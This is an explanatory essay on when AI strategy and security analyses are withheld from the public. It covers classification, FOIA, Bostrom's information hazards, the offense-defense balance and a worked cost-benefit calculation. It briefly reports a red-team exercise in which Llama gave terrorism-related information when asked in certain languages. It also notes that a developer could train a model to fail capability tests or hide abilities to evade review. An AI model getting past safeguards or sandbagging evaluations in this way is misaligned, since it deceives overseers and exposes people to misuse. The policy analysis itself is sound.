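# Restricting AI strategy and security analyses to vetted readers

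## What does it mean to restrict an AI analysis to vetted readers?

Restricting an AI analysis to vetted readers means giving a document about AI strategy or security only to people or organisations that have been checked for trustworthiness, while the public gets a shortened version or nothing. The check can be as strict as the background investigation for a security clearance or as light as an invitation to a meeting. Weapons researchers and intelligence services have restricted documents this way for generations. Writers on AI began doing so recently, as governments started to treat the most capable AI systems as a security matter.

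The concern centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is as useful to a thief as to the hospital's engineers. In June 2026, President Trump addressed this concern in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release.

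Much of the sensitive writing, though, comes from outside government, from think tanks, consultancies and AI companies. These private authors often have no legal duty to keep a risky analysis secret and no legal mechanism for doing so.

### The documents

A strategy paper sets out what a country or company stands to gain or lose from AI, where its rivals stand, and what it should do next. Most such papers are public. For example, the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compares the United States and China by their language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications, all of which an outsider can count. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, was also open with its 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than humans at all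 tasks) until 2040, which it showed first to the reporters who wrote Axios' *First look* (2026). When an author does withhold part of a strategy paper, it is usually the part a rival could act on, such as the first move a government would make in a crisis.

Assessments of security weaknesses are more sensitive, because they explain how someone could steal, spy on or disable an AI system. Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, combined such an assessment with a strategy paper in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on the work, interviewing over 100 specialists and visiting data centres with former special forces operators. One attack in their report would cost as little as $20,000 and could knock out a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report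 Says*. The public can read what the attack would cost and the damage it would do, but not how it works. Withholding the method seems sensible, since the figures alone are enough to justify spending on defence. However, a data centre operator who isn't among the vetted readers learns that a cheap attack exists without learning what to fix.

Test results record what a model can do and how its safeguards fail. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government unit that tests frontier models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which announced the findings on its website. Other results contain working instructions for misuse. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers spent two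 days in October 2024 attacking several AI systems, in an exercise NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups if the user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Any reader can use a finding like that until the developer fixes the model. Even a score alone can help a criminal by showing which model is best at breaking into networks.

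The last kind is the rules by which a government reviews models, which look the least dangerous. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the rules, that officials must store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who opens them. The same people said the rules cover closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which the drafters clearly defined.

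Some of this could plausibly need protection. A developer who knew the exact threshold could build a model to fall just short of it, and a spy who knew the trusted partners would know where to look for an unreleased model. Neither concern applies to ordinary procedure, such as who makes the decision and how long it may take. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the same distinction in an interview for The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He said the government might well have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

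### From open publication to classification

With full publication, the author or the author's employer decides to release the document, and readers can pass it on without risk. If the author is a government unit, however, its superiors can later reverse that decision. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story.

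Redaction is the removal or masking of passages before a document is released. Private authors decide for themselves what to redact. Harris and Harris replaced words with rows of asterisks and randomised the length of each row, since a row as long as the missing text would be a clue. Nine asterisks in a sentence about an AI company, for example, would narrow the name to Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others. They masked strategy as well as attack methods. Their summary calls for "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the strategic situation, but asterisks cover the description of these capabilities. Anyone may copy the public version. The full text circulated inside the White House, by the brothers' account, and a recipient's duties there depend on what he or she promised and on any rules of the office.

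Government agencies have less freedom to choose what they mask. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated in one FOIA dispute that an agency must delete the exempt parts of a record and release the rest, unless the two are "inextricably intertwined", and that a federal court can order the agency to produce what it has improperly withheld. FOIA does not apply to think tanks or AI companies, so someone who wants the masked part of a private report can only ask for it, or hope that an agency holds a copy and will release it.

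The holder of a document can show all of it to a few chosen outsiders on terms the holder sets, usually in a nondisclosure contract. Companies share material with governments in a similar way. In 2025 OpenAI gave researchers at the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. Governments also share material with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the White House went through its new review rules with invited firms in August 2026 and did not inform the firms it hadn't invited.

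The penalties for breaking such an agreement are a lawsuit for breach of contract, the loss of future access and perhaps the loss of a job. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security, so the case shows why outsiders may distrust an employer's account of what counts as a leak. A journalist who receives a leaked copy is not bound by the agreement, because they never signed it.

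Controlled unclassified information is unclassified US government information whose handling and release are limited by a law, regulation or government-wide policy. An agency can apply the label only on one of those grounds. In a September 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives told agencies to specify a date or event that ends the control on each item, and to run a process for people to challenge the label (ISOO, 2026).

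The penalty for misusing such a document depends on the law that authorizes the label. Agency heads may also discipline their own staff where they already have that power, and an agency must tell any contractor who gets access what the penalties are. These controls can cover a consultancy's own work if it writes a weakness assessment for a federal agency. The notice binds members of the public only where a law, regulation or contract applies it to them.

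Classification is a government's formal marking of information whose disclosure would damage national security. The marking places legal duties on those who hold the information. American officials use three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with higher levels for information whose disclosure they expect to do more damage. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still in force in the summer of 2026. It allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority to classify information, but only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A think tank therefore cannot classify a paper it wrote with its own money and sources. The government generally cannot classify that paper either, even if the contents are alarming, except in special fields such as nuclear weapons design.

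An official or contractor who passes on a classified document can lose their clearance and job, and may be prosecuted. People who think something is classified unnecessarily can appeal, but the process is slow. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO director Michael Thomas reported that the government's final appeals panel had a backlog of over 1,200 cases. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline to respond.

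These arrangements are ordered roughly from the lightest legal consequences to the heaviest, not by number of readers. Thousands of cleared officials may read a Secret report, while only five people may ever see a company's internal memo that no government has marked. A document can be unpublished without being classified, and the White House's review rules are the clearest example. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold for coverage, but it does not designate the rules themselves as classified. When reporters asked for the rules, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

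By the autumn the government's position was less clear. In a letter of 30 October, answering a FOIA lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, it withheld all seven pages of the rules and cited the national security exemption, among other grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). That exemption applies only to properly classified information. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone had classified all or part of the text or the official had spoken imprecisely in August.

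### Why a document stays unseen

Holders most readily cite security, arguing that an enemy or a criminal could use the contents. The masked $20,000 attack is a good example because the harm is specific and a reader can see roughly how disclosure would lead to it. Other appeals to security are vaguer. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy around the review rules cited national security and the evolving nature of the document. The second reason is that the work was unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's announcement that the rules were complete.

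Commercial confidentiality protects the business of whoever supplied the information. An AI company might refuse to let officials test an unreleased model without a promise that its rivals will learn nothing about it. This reason can account for much of what looks like state secrecy. Of the 30 records that the government withheld in October, 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said the names came from confidential customer lists that the White House's cyber office had received for national security purposes. The government claimed both the commercial and the national security exemptions for these messages. The two interests can overlap, since a spy could also use a customer list to choose targets. But they call for different remedies, because a company can waive its own commercial interest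 but not the nation's security interest.

Political convenience can also be a reason to restrict an analysis, though nobody records it as the official one. NIST never published the report on its 2024 exercise with the 139 bypasses. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. The evidence is thin because the sources are anonymous and differ on the motive, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The case is instructive because there was also a respectable security argument for restricting the report, which described working methods of misuse. NIST could have masked those methods and published the rest.

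The public can't tell which of the three motives led to a restriction, because the document is missing in every case. This leaves open when keeping an analysis from the public prevents a harm that publishing it would have caused, and who, apart from the people who withheld it, can check whether they had good reason.

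## How can a true analysis of AI strategy do harm?

The case for restricting AI analyses rests mostly on the worry that someone will use a correct analysis in a way that causes harm, rather than that a mistaken one will mislead its readers. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People who study catastrophic risks have since adopted the paper's vocabulary.

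The definition is broad enough to cover a film review that gives away the ending, though as a small hazard. Information can also be a hazard without ever causing harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous, which creates a hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Its author added, in reply to a reader, that information can carry a risk of harm and still be worth sharing. So an official who calls an AI analysis an information hazard has given a reason to consider withholding it, but has not shown that it should be withheld.

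### How dangerous information travels

Bostrom sorted information hazards by the form the information takes and, separately, by the damage it does. The simplest form is the data hazard, in which specific data are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a successful test shows everyone else that such a bomb is possible.

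An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are many ways to do damage, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, they suggest to the attacker that viruses are more promising than explosives. Relying on open sources therefore removes only part of a security paper's risk, because the paper still saves an attacker the work of collecting and ranking the facts.

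Bostrom thought people easily overlook the remaining forms. A template hazard arises when someone copies an example. A rival could imitate the way an AI company organises its research, for instance, without learning any of its technical secrets. A signalling hazard arises when an act or statement reveals something about the person behind it. Bostrom's example is a scholar who avoids an important subject because it also attracts cranks and working on it would look bad. In AI strategy, the more likely case is a defence ministry that publishes a long study of sabotaging foreign data centres and so reveals something about its intentions to foreign governments, whatever the study concludes. An evocation hazard arises because a vivid description can provoke states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not. For example, a story about defeat by a rival's AI may alarm a minister more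 than a table containing the same forecast.

### The damage

The enemy hazard is the harm in Bostrom's catalogue most relevant to AI strategy; many of the others, such as disappointment at bad news, have little to do with the subject. An enemy hazard arises when an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by learning something. A burglar, for example, is more likely to succeed if he knows where the money is and when the owner will be home. Bostrom noted that a country can create this hazard through its own research. If it develops a weapon and foreign spies obtain the blueprints, its soldiers may face that weapon in the next war.

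Information can harm people by helping their competitors, even when nobody wishes to hurt them. Bostrom called this a competitiveness hazard and gave the example of a job applicant who loses out to a rival who knew more. He called the special case in which a firm is harmed because another firm obtains its intellectual property an intellectual property hazard.

In a commitment hazard, people are worse off because of their own knowledge. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve in time, and the other driver, seeing this, will probably give way. Bostrom suggested that similar reasoning may have led the Cold War superpowers to keep some ambiguity in their strategic postures. A government's threat to take a step that might escalate beyond its control depends on uncertainty about what would follow, so a study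 that removed the uncertainty could weaken the threat.

The prospect of embarrassment can also do harm. Bostrom cited a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings had stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. Officials who review AI models might also write less frankly if they expected publication. But this argument is easy to abuse, because officials who only want to avoid criticism can make it too.

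### From weaknesses to plans

A list of data-centre weaknesses can serve as a target list. A saboteur who reads it can skip the work that went into it, which includes visiting the sites, comparing the faults and working out which matter most. Bostrom observed that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Leaving out the method of attack, as Harris and Harris did, lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the reader still learns which part of the building deserves attention. The risk falls as operators fix the faults, although buildings take longer to repair than software.

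*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing the question sets used to test a model for dangerous abilities is risky, because other people could fine-tune a model on them (train it further on those examples) and so give it the abilities. The paper also urges caution over the techniques evaluators use to draw out such abilities. A developer could instead use the questions to train a model to fail the tests.

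A developer who knew the threshold for government review could aim just below it, or release a version that hid some of its ability. This risk is more plausible than documented, and honest developers need to know the threshold to comply. A government could publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do, so that developers would have to guess how their models would score.

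Suppose a respected analyst predicts that the first country to build a certain kind of AI will soon have a decisive advantage over all the others. A government that believes the prediction has a reason to hurry and to skip safety work that would slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this incentive with a set of payoffs. If only one of two rival countries races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, but if both race, each gets 1. A government that expects its rival to race therefore does better by racing too.

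The same paper argues against racing and considers it unclear whether even an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly enables the next, would give the leader a decisive advantage. Forecasts can speed up a race whether or not they are true. Bostrom's definition, however, covers only true information, and when a forecast is published, nobody knows whether it is true.

Some people think this has already happened. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading labs. If he is right, a general argument with no technical content did more to speed up AI than most technical papers. His claim is hard to test because nobody knows who would have started such companies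 without the warnings.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

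The researchers predicted before the experiment that players would behave more safely when the risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would also matter. The data supported neither prediction. Further analysis of 338 participants' later-round choices found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The link with being ahead or behind was not robust. When both players had just chosen safely, the association between a lead and safer play was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for players' first-round choices.

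This fits the worry that news of a rival's lead makes people reckless. But Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the size of the risk, not what players knew about each other, so they did not test whether hiding the standings would have made anyone safer.

Game theorists have studied that question with formal models. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that a race is more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and a later journal article on the same kind of model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), found that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Each competitor in these models trades safety against performance, and a disaster would hurt them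 all. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close reduce safety to win. In less decisive races the first effect is larger, so public knowledge makes everyone safer.

A comparison of American and Chinese AI, like the SCSP memorandum, could therefore ease or intensify a race, depending on the size of the gap it showed. A forecast of imminent decisive advantage is more worrying, because both sides would learn from it that they are in the kind of race where knowing the gap is dangerous. These results describe idealised competitors, whereas real governments have spies and may know roughly where their rivals stand before a think tank publishes.

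Descriptions of research methods do harm more directly. The main concern in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is that sharing algorithms and code would narrow the gap between the leading developers. Developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. If the leader then needed six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system, pausing that long might hand the lead to someone less careful. A strategy paper can contribute to this if it explains one laboratory's lead in enough detail for others to copy its methods.

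Bostrom allowed that openness about methods might do little harm while very advanced AI was still far off, because the information would have spread by the critical time anyway. This argument gets weaker as such systems get closer.

Finally, a published plan shows an opponent what to counter and which defences to build first. *Against racing to AGI* discusses attacks meant to slow a rival's progress, and notes that better defences at AI companies and data centres could thwart them. But a government that hopes to deter an opponent must reveal that it can respond, so it may want to announce that a capability exists while hiding how it works, as Harris and Harris did with their "denial capabilities".

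### Operational detail and general argument

Most of these examples contain both operational detail and general argument. Operational detail is information that helps a reader carry out a particular act, such as how to disable a data centre, where a weak site is or what wording defeats a safeguard. General argument, such as the claim that data centres need better protection, concerns what is likely, what matters and what people should do. The simplest policy would be to publish the argument and withhold the detail.

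In *Informational Hazards and the Cost-Effectiveness of Open Discussion of Catastrophic Risks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Alexey Turchin argued that openly discussing catastrophic risks in general helps defenders more than attackers, because people trying to prevent a catastrophe need the full list of risks, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. He also argued that secrecy stops anyone from comparing risks that separate groups are studying. He thought people overestimated the danger from asteroids, which scientists discuss openly, and underestimated the danger from biology, which they discuss less.

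A biosecurity researcher who replied to Turchin denied that technical information can be neatly separated from broader ideas about risk. Sometimes the hard step is seeing that something could be misused at all, and the details are comparatively easy to work out afterwards, so the general idea contains most of the danger. The researcher was not reassured by the thought that a competent attacker would have found the idea anyway, because most criminals and terrorists are not masterminds and may learn from an article what they would never have worked out themselves. On this view, it is better to tell the few people who can reduce the risk before considering a public discussion.

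The objection to a neat line seems right, and it applies to AI. Suppose a paper pointed out that a country's entire AI programme depended on one little-known supplier. That sentence would name a target without giving any technical detail. Recommendations also leak information. If a paper urges the government to protect cooling systems first, the reader can guess that they are vulnerable.

The advice to tell only a few people applies less well to AI strategy. The researcher said that in biology the people who matter for a given risk are usually few and known, and thought the same was probably true elsewhere. It probably is true for a flaw in a particular data centre. But a decision to race another country, or to delay a technology, involves legislatures, allied governments, many companies and the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that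 found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. No organisation has a complete list of the people who need to hear an argument about such a race, and some of those who most need to hear it are unlikely to be chosen as vetted readers. The same paper warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make robust public debate harder.

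The harm an analysis can do also depends on how familiar its argument already is. An article that drew attention to a weakness buried in an engineering journal could do real damage. Another article saying that the United States and China are competing over AI would probably do almost none, because every government that might act on it has heard it many times. Two published positions are therefore too strong for AI strategy. Turchin held that discussing something already public creates no hazard, and gave AI risk as his example. Bostrom had called that reasoning a mistake, because further discussion can make a known idea more prominent.

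In his work on openness, Bostrom treated general information about an AI project more favourably than its code. He generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He expected openness about capabilities and forecasts to help society prepare, but thought it might make a race worse. He also described, without taking sides, the disagreement over who should hear about capabilities and forecasts. Technocrats fear that wide public involvement would produce "more heat than light", while supporters of direct democracy object to leaving such decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders.

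On balance, a general argument about AI strategy is hazardous mainly when it is new and when having the idea is harder than acting on it. A forecast of decisive advantage is the most difficult exception, because it can do harm just by being persuasive. But outsiders especially need to check such forecasts, because a government that privately accepts a wrong one may start a needless race.

### What Bostrom's typology leaves undecided

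*Information Hazards* catalogues the ways information can do harm. Bostrom wrote that he would not try to determine how common or serious the harms were, or how they compared with the benefits of information, and he placed the policy implications outside the paper's scope. Two officials can therefore agree that a report on data centres creates an enemy hazard but disagree about whether the danger is trivial or enormous. The paper provides no method for estimating the size of the danger and no rule for when to withhold the report.

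People who work with dangerous information have wanted a rule for identifying it. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), suggests an "infohazard manual" with clearer guidance on what counts as hazardous, even if it leaned towards caution.

Bostrom was also more wary of secrecy than officials who borrow his terms might suggest. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When partial information causes the harm, releasing more may be the remedy. He warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which he called rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried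 to ban it.

He also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders demand secrecy. Here he drew on Arthur Kantrowitz, who had argued in "The Weapon of Openness" that access to secrets gives people status and power. According to a summary in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz believed that secrecy in military technology does more harm than good in the long run, even for a country that only wants to stay ahead of its adversaries. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions, which would include most general arguments about AI strategy but very few instructions for disabling a data centre.

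## How is the harm of publishing weighed against the harm of withholding?

Bostrom left open how to compare the harm of publishing with the good it does. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offered a framework for one part of that comparison, namely whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse.

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after warning the vendor. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile.

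### What tips the balance

Publishing does little to help attackers who would have worked out the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Authors often add that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought authors should disregard that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right, because otherwise every author could justify publishing by saying that others would do it.

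Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything a reader needs to do harm, while others help only readers who already have money and expertise. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For a cheap attack on a data centre, a leading intelligence service may already know the method and a lone vandal may be unable to get past security, so the main beneficiary could be a criminal group or a smaller state.

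The same two questions apply to defenders, who may also already know the information or be unable to act on it. Three more apply only to defenders: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. For example, a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but fixing a flaw in a common type of door lock requires visiting every door that has one.

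### Why software is a doubtful guide

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosure often works for software because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and other people are fairly likely to find the flaw anyway. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to that building. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack, for example by building a better bunker.

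Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse were often hard to fix, like flaws in locks and unlike flaws in software, because many of them are social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects fake speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening everyone's calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. The defenders are also sometimes large technology companies that would probably have discovered the same thing unaided, so they learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

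This reasoning applies well to an assessment of data-centre weaknesses, because buildings, like locks, are slow to fix. It is less suited to a forecast that one country will soon gain a decisive advantage, because the main danger there is a race, and Shevlane and Dafoe left military instability out of their analysis. They also left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and civilian control, and said that for this reason nobody should settle publication policy by their framework alone.

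### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The contrast between software and AI has become less clear since 2020, because AI has made software harder to defend. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for warning the vendor first and publishing later to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before anyone rediscovers it, and attackers must need a fairly long time to work backwards from the patch to the flaw. AI agents now threaten all three. They can find the same flaw cheaply and independently, and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Attackers can also infer from a patch that the program has similar flaws, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, and may find them before the vendor does.

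Public records are less alarming so far. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of data on software flaws. The number of flaws disclosed more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. They also cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in large organisations, so software was perhaps never as easy to defend as the 2020 argument assumed.

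Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, but did not release it to the public. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. These results are encouraging for a policy of restricting the tool and publishing what it finds. However, attacks on any given flaw are so rare that the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise, and Mosk could not see whether users had installed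 the fixes.

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue and argues that if flaws arrive faster than an organisation can fix them, finding more does not necessarily make it safer. The same could be true of a government office that receives more warnings about its data centres than its engineers can act on.

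Landolt and colleagues used game theory to compare releasing a new AI model to everyone, withholding it from everyone, and giving it to defenders first. In their game, an attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides switched from an older AI model to Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders ended up hardly better off. Giving defenders a head start of about 168 days brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

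The inputs are weak, since the researchers estimated the AI models' abilities by asking a single language model to play five different security experts. The calculation also assumes that nothing leaks to attackers during the head start. The logic still seems sound for documents that describe something fixable. It is of little use for a strategic forecast, because nobody has anything to repair before the rest of the world reads it.

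Shevlane and Dafoe also suggested that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish them more freely. But *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences in security conferences and journals, compared with 332 and 297 in AI venues. Attack papers can also help defenders, so these counts are better evidence of what earns researchers credit than of the net effect of publishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance towards safety as still an open question.

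### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose an analyst has found a weakness in the country's AI data centres. If a rival used the finding, it would do damage worth 100 units. There is a 5% chance that a rival who learned of it from the analysis would use it. If the rival already has the finding, publication does no extra harm. The expected cost of publishing is then:

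P(rival lacks the finding) × P(rival uses it) × damage

If the analysis is restricted, the expected harm from leaks is the harm of publishing it multiplied by the chance of a leak. If n people read it and each leaks it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Suppose r is 0.5%. Suppose also that open scrutiny, which finds errors and prompts repairs, is worth 3 units, and that scrutiny by vetted readers alone is worth 1.2.

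Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival lacks the finding, and there are 200 vetted readers. Publishing has an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.05 × 100 = 2 and a benefit of 3, a net gain of 1.0. The chance of a leak is 63%, so restriction has an expected harm of about 1.3 and a benefit of 1.2, a net loss of about 0.1. Now suppose the chance that the rival lacks the finding is 90%, and there are only 20 readers. Publishing has an expected harm of 4.5 and a net loss of 1.5. The chance of a leak is below 10%, so restriction has an expected harm of about 0.4 and a net gain of about 0.8. The table also shows the other two combinations.

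| Chance that the rival lacks the finding | Vetted readers | Net value of publishing | Net value of restricting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| 40% | 20 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 90% | 200 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 20 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

The value of publishing depends only on how likely the rival is to lack the finding, and it is zero when that probability is 60%. The value of restricting depends heavily on the number of readers. Even when the rival very probably lacks the finding, restricting is not worthwhile with more than 61 readers. A long list of trusted readers can be the worst option. With 200 readers, restricting does worse than publishing in both cases, because it keeps most of the risk and gives up more than half of the benefit.

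Showing the analysis to nobody would score zero, which is better than both alternatives in the third row. But that score makes secrecy look better than it is, because it ignores the data-centre operators who would keep running a facility with a security flaw. The example also assumes that vetted scrutiny is worth 1.2 whether there are 20 readers or 200, although fewer readers would probably catch fewer mistakes.

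Nobody can measure the inputs to this comparison well. The harm of publishing depends most on the chance that a rival lacks the finding, and the evidence on that chance conflicts even in software, where people can count flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, previously unknown flaws each year, which suggests that a rival usually lacks the finding.

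The estimate may not hold when AI does the searching. In *PROBE* (2026), AI coding agents agreed with one another far more than with human maintainers about which bugs to report. If one model found a known bug in all nine of its attempts, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs the first model never found. An analyst who found a weakness with an AI model's help should therefore suspect that a rival with a similar model has found it too.

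On the other hand, David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three other models the files in which Mythos Preview had reportedly found six flaws, and only 6 of 54 attempts identified the right one. That gap may not last, since Lbath and colleagues found that within months, models anyone can download could find and confirm flaws as independently as earlier systems had. The right probability may therefore differ for each rival and change before officials agree on it. That probability is even harder to estimate for strategic ideas, because there is no register of what foreign ministries have already considered.

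The 5% chance of use is no more certain. If it were 10%, publishing in the first case would lose 1.0 instead of gaining 1.0. If it were 2%, publishing in the second case would gain 1.2, slightly more than restricting. Experts could defend any of these figures. The damage figure is for an event that may never have happened, and the value of scrutiny depends on mistakes that nobody has found yet.

The leak formula also has problems. An organisation can count only the leaks it discovers, so its estimate of r is probably too low. Leaks are also not independent across readers, because a single intrusion into a shared server exposes everyone's copy. On the other hand, the formula may overstate the harm, because it treats any leak as equivalent to publication on the first day, and a leak that comes after the repairs may do little harm. The calculation is more useful for identifying where two officials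 disagree than for deciding what they should do.

### When several groups hold the same secret

Often several groups hold the same dangerous information, and any of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that this makes publication too likely, even if every group means well.

Suppose that publishing an analysis would do more harm than good, and that ten groups hold it. Each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the harm and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. The general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, has the same form as the leak formula because one release is enough in both cases. A vetted reader who leaks a document out of conscience is also deciding alone that it should be public.

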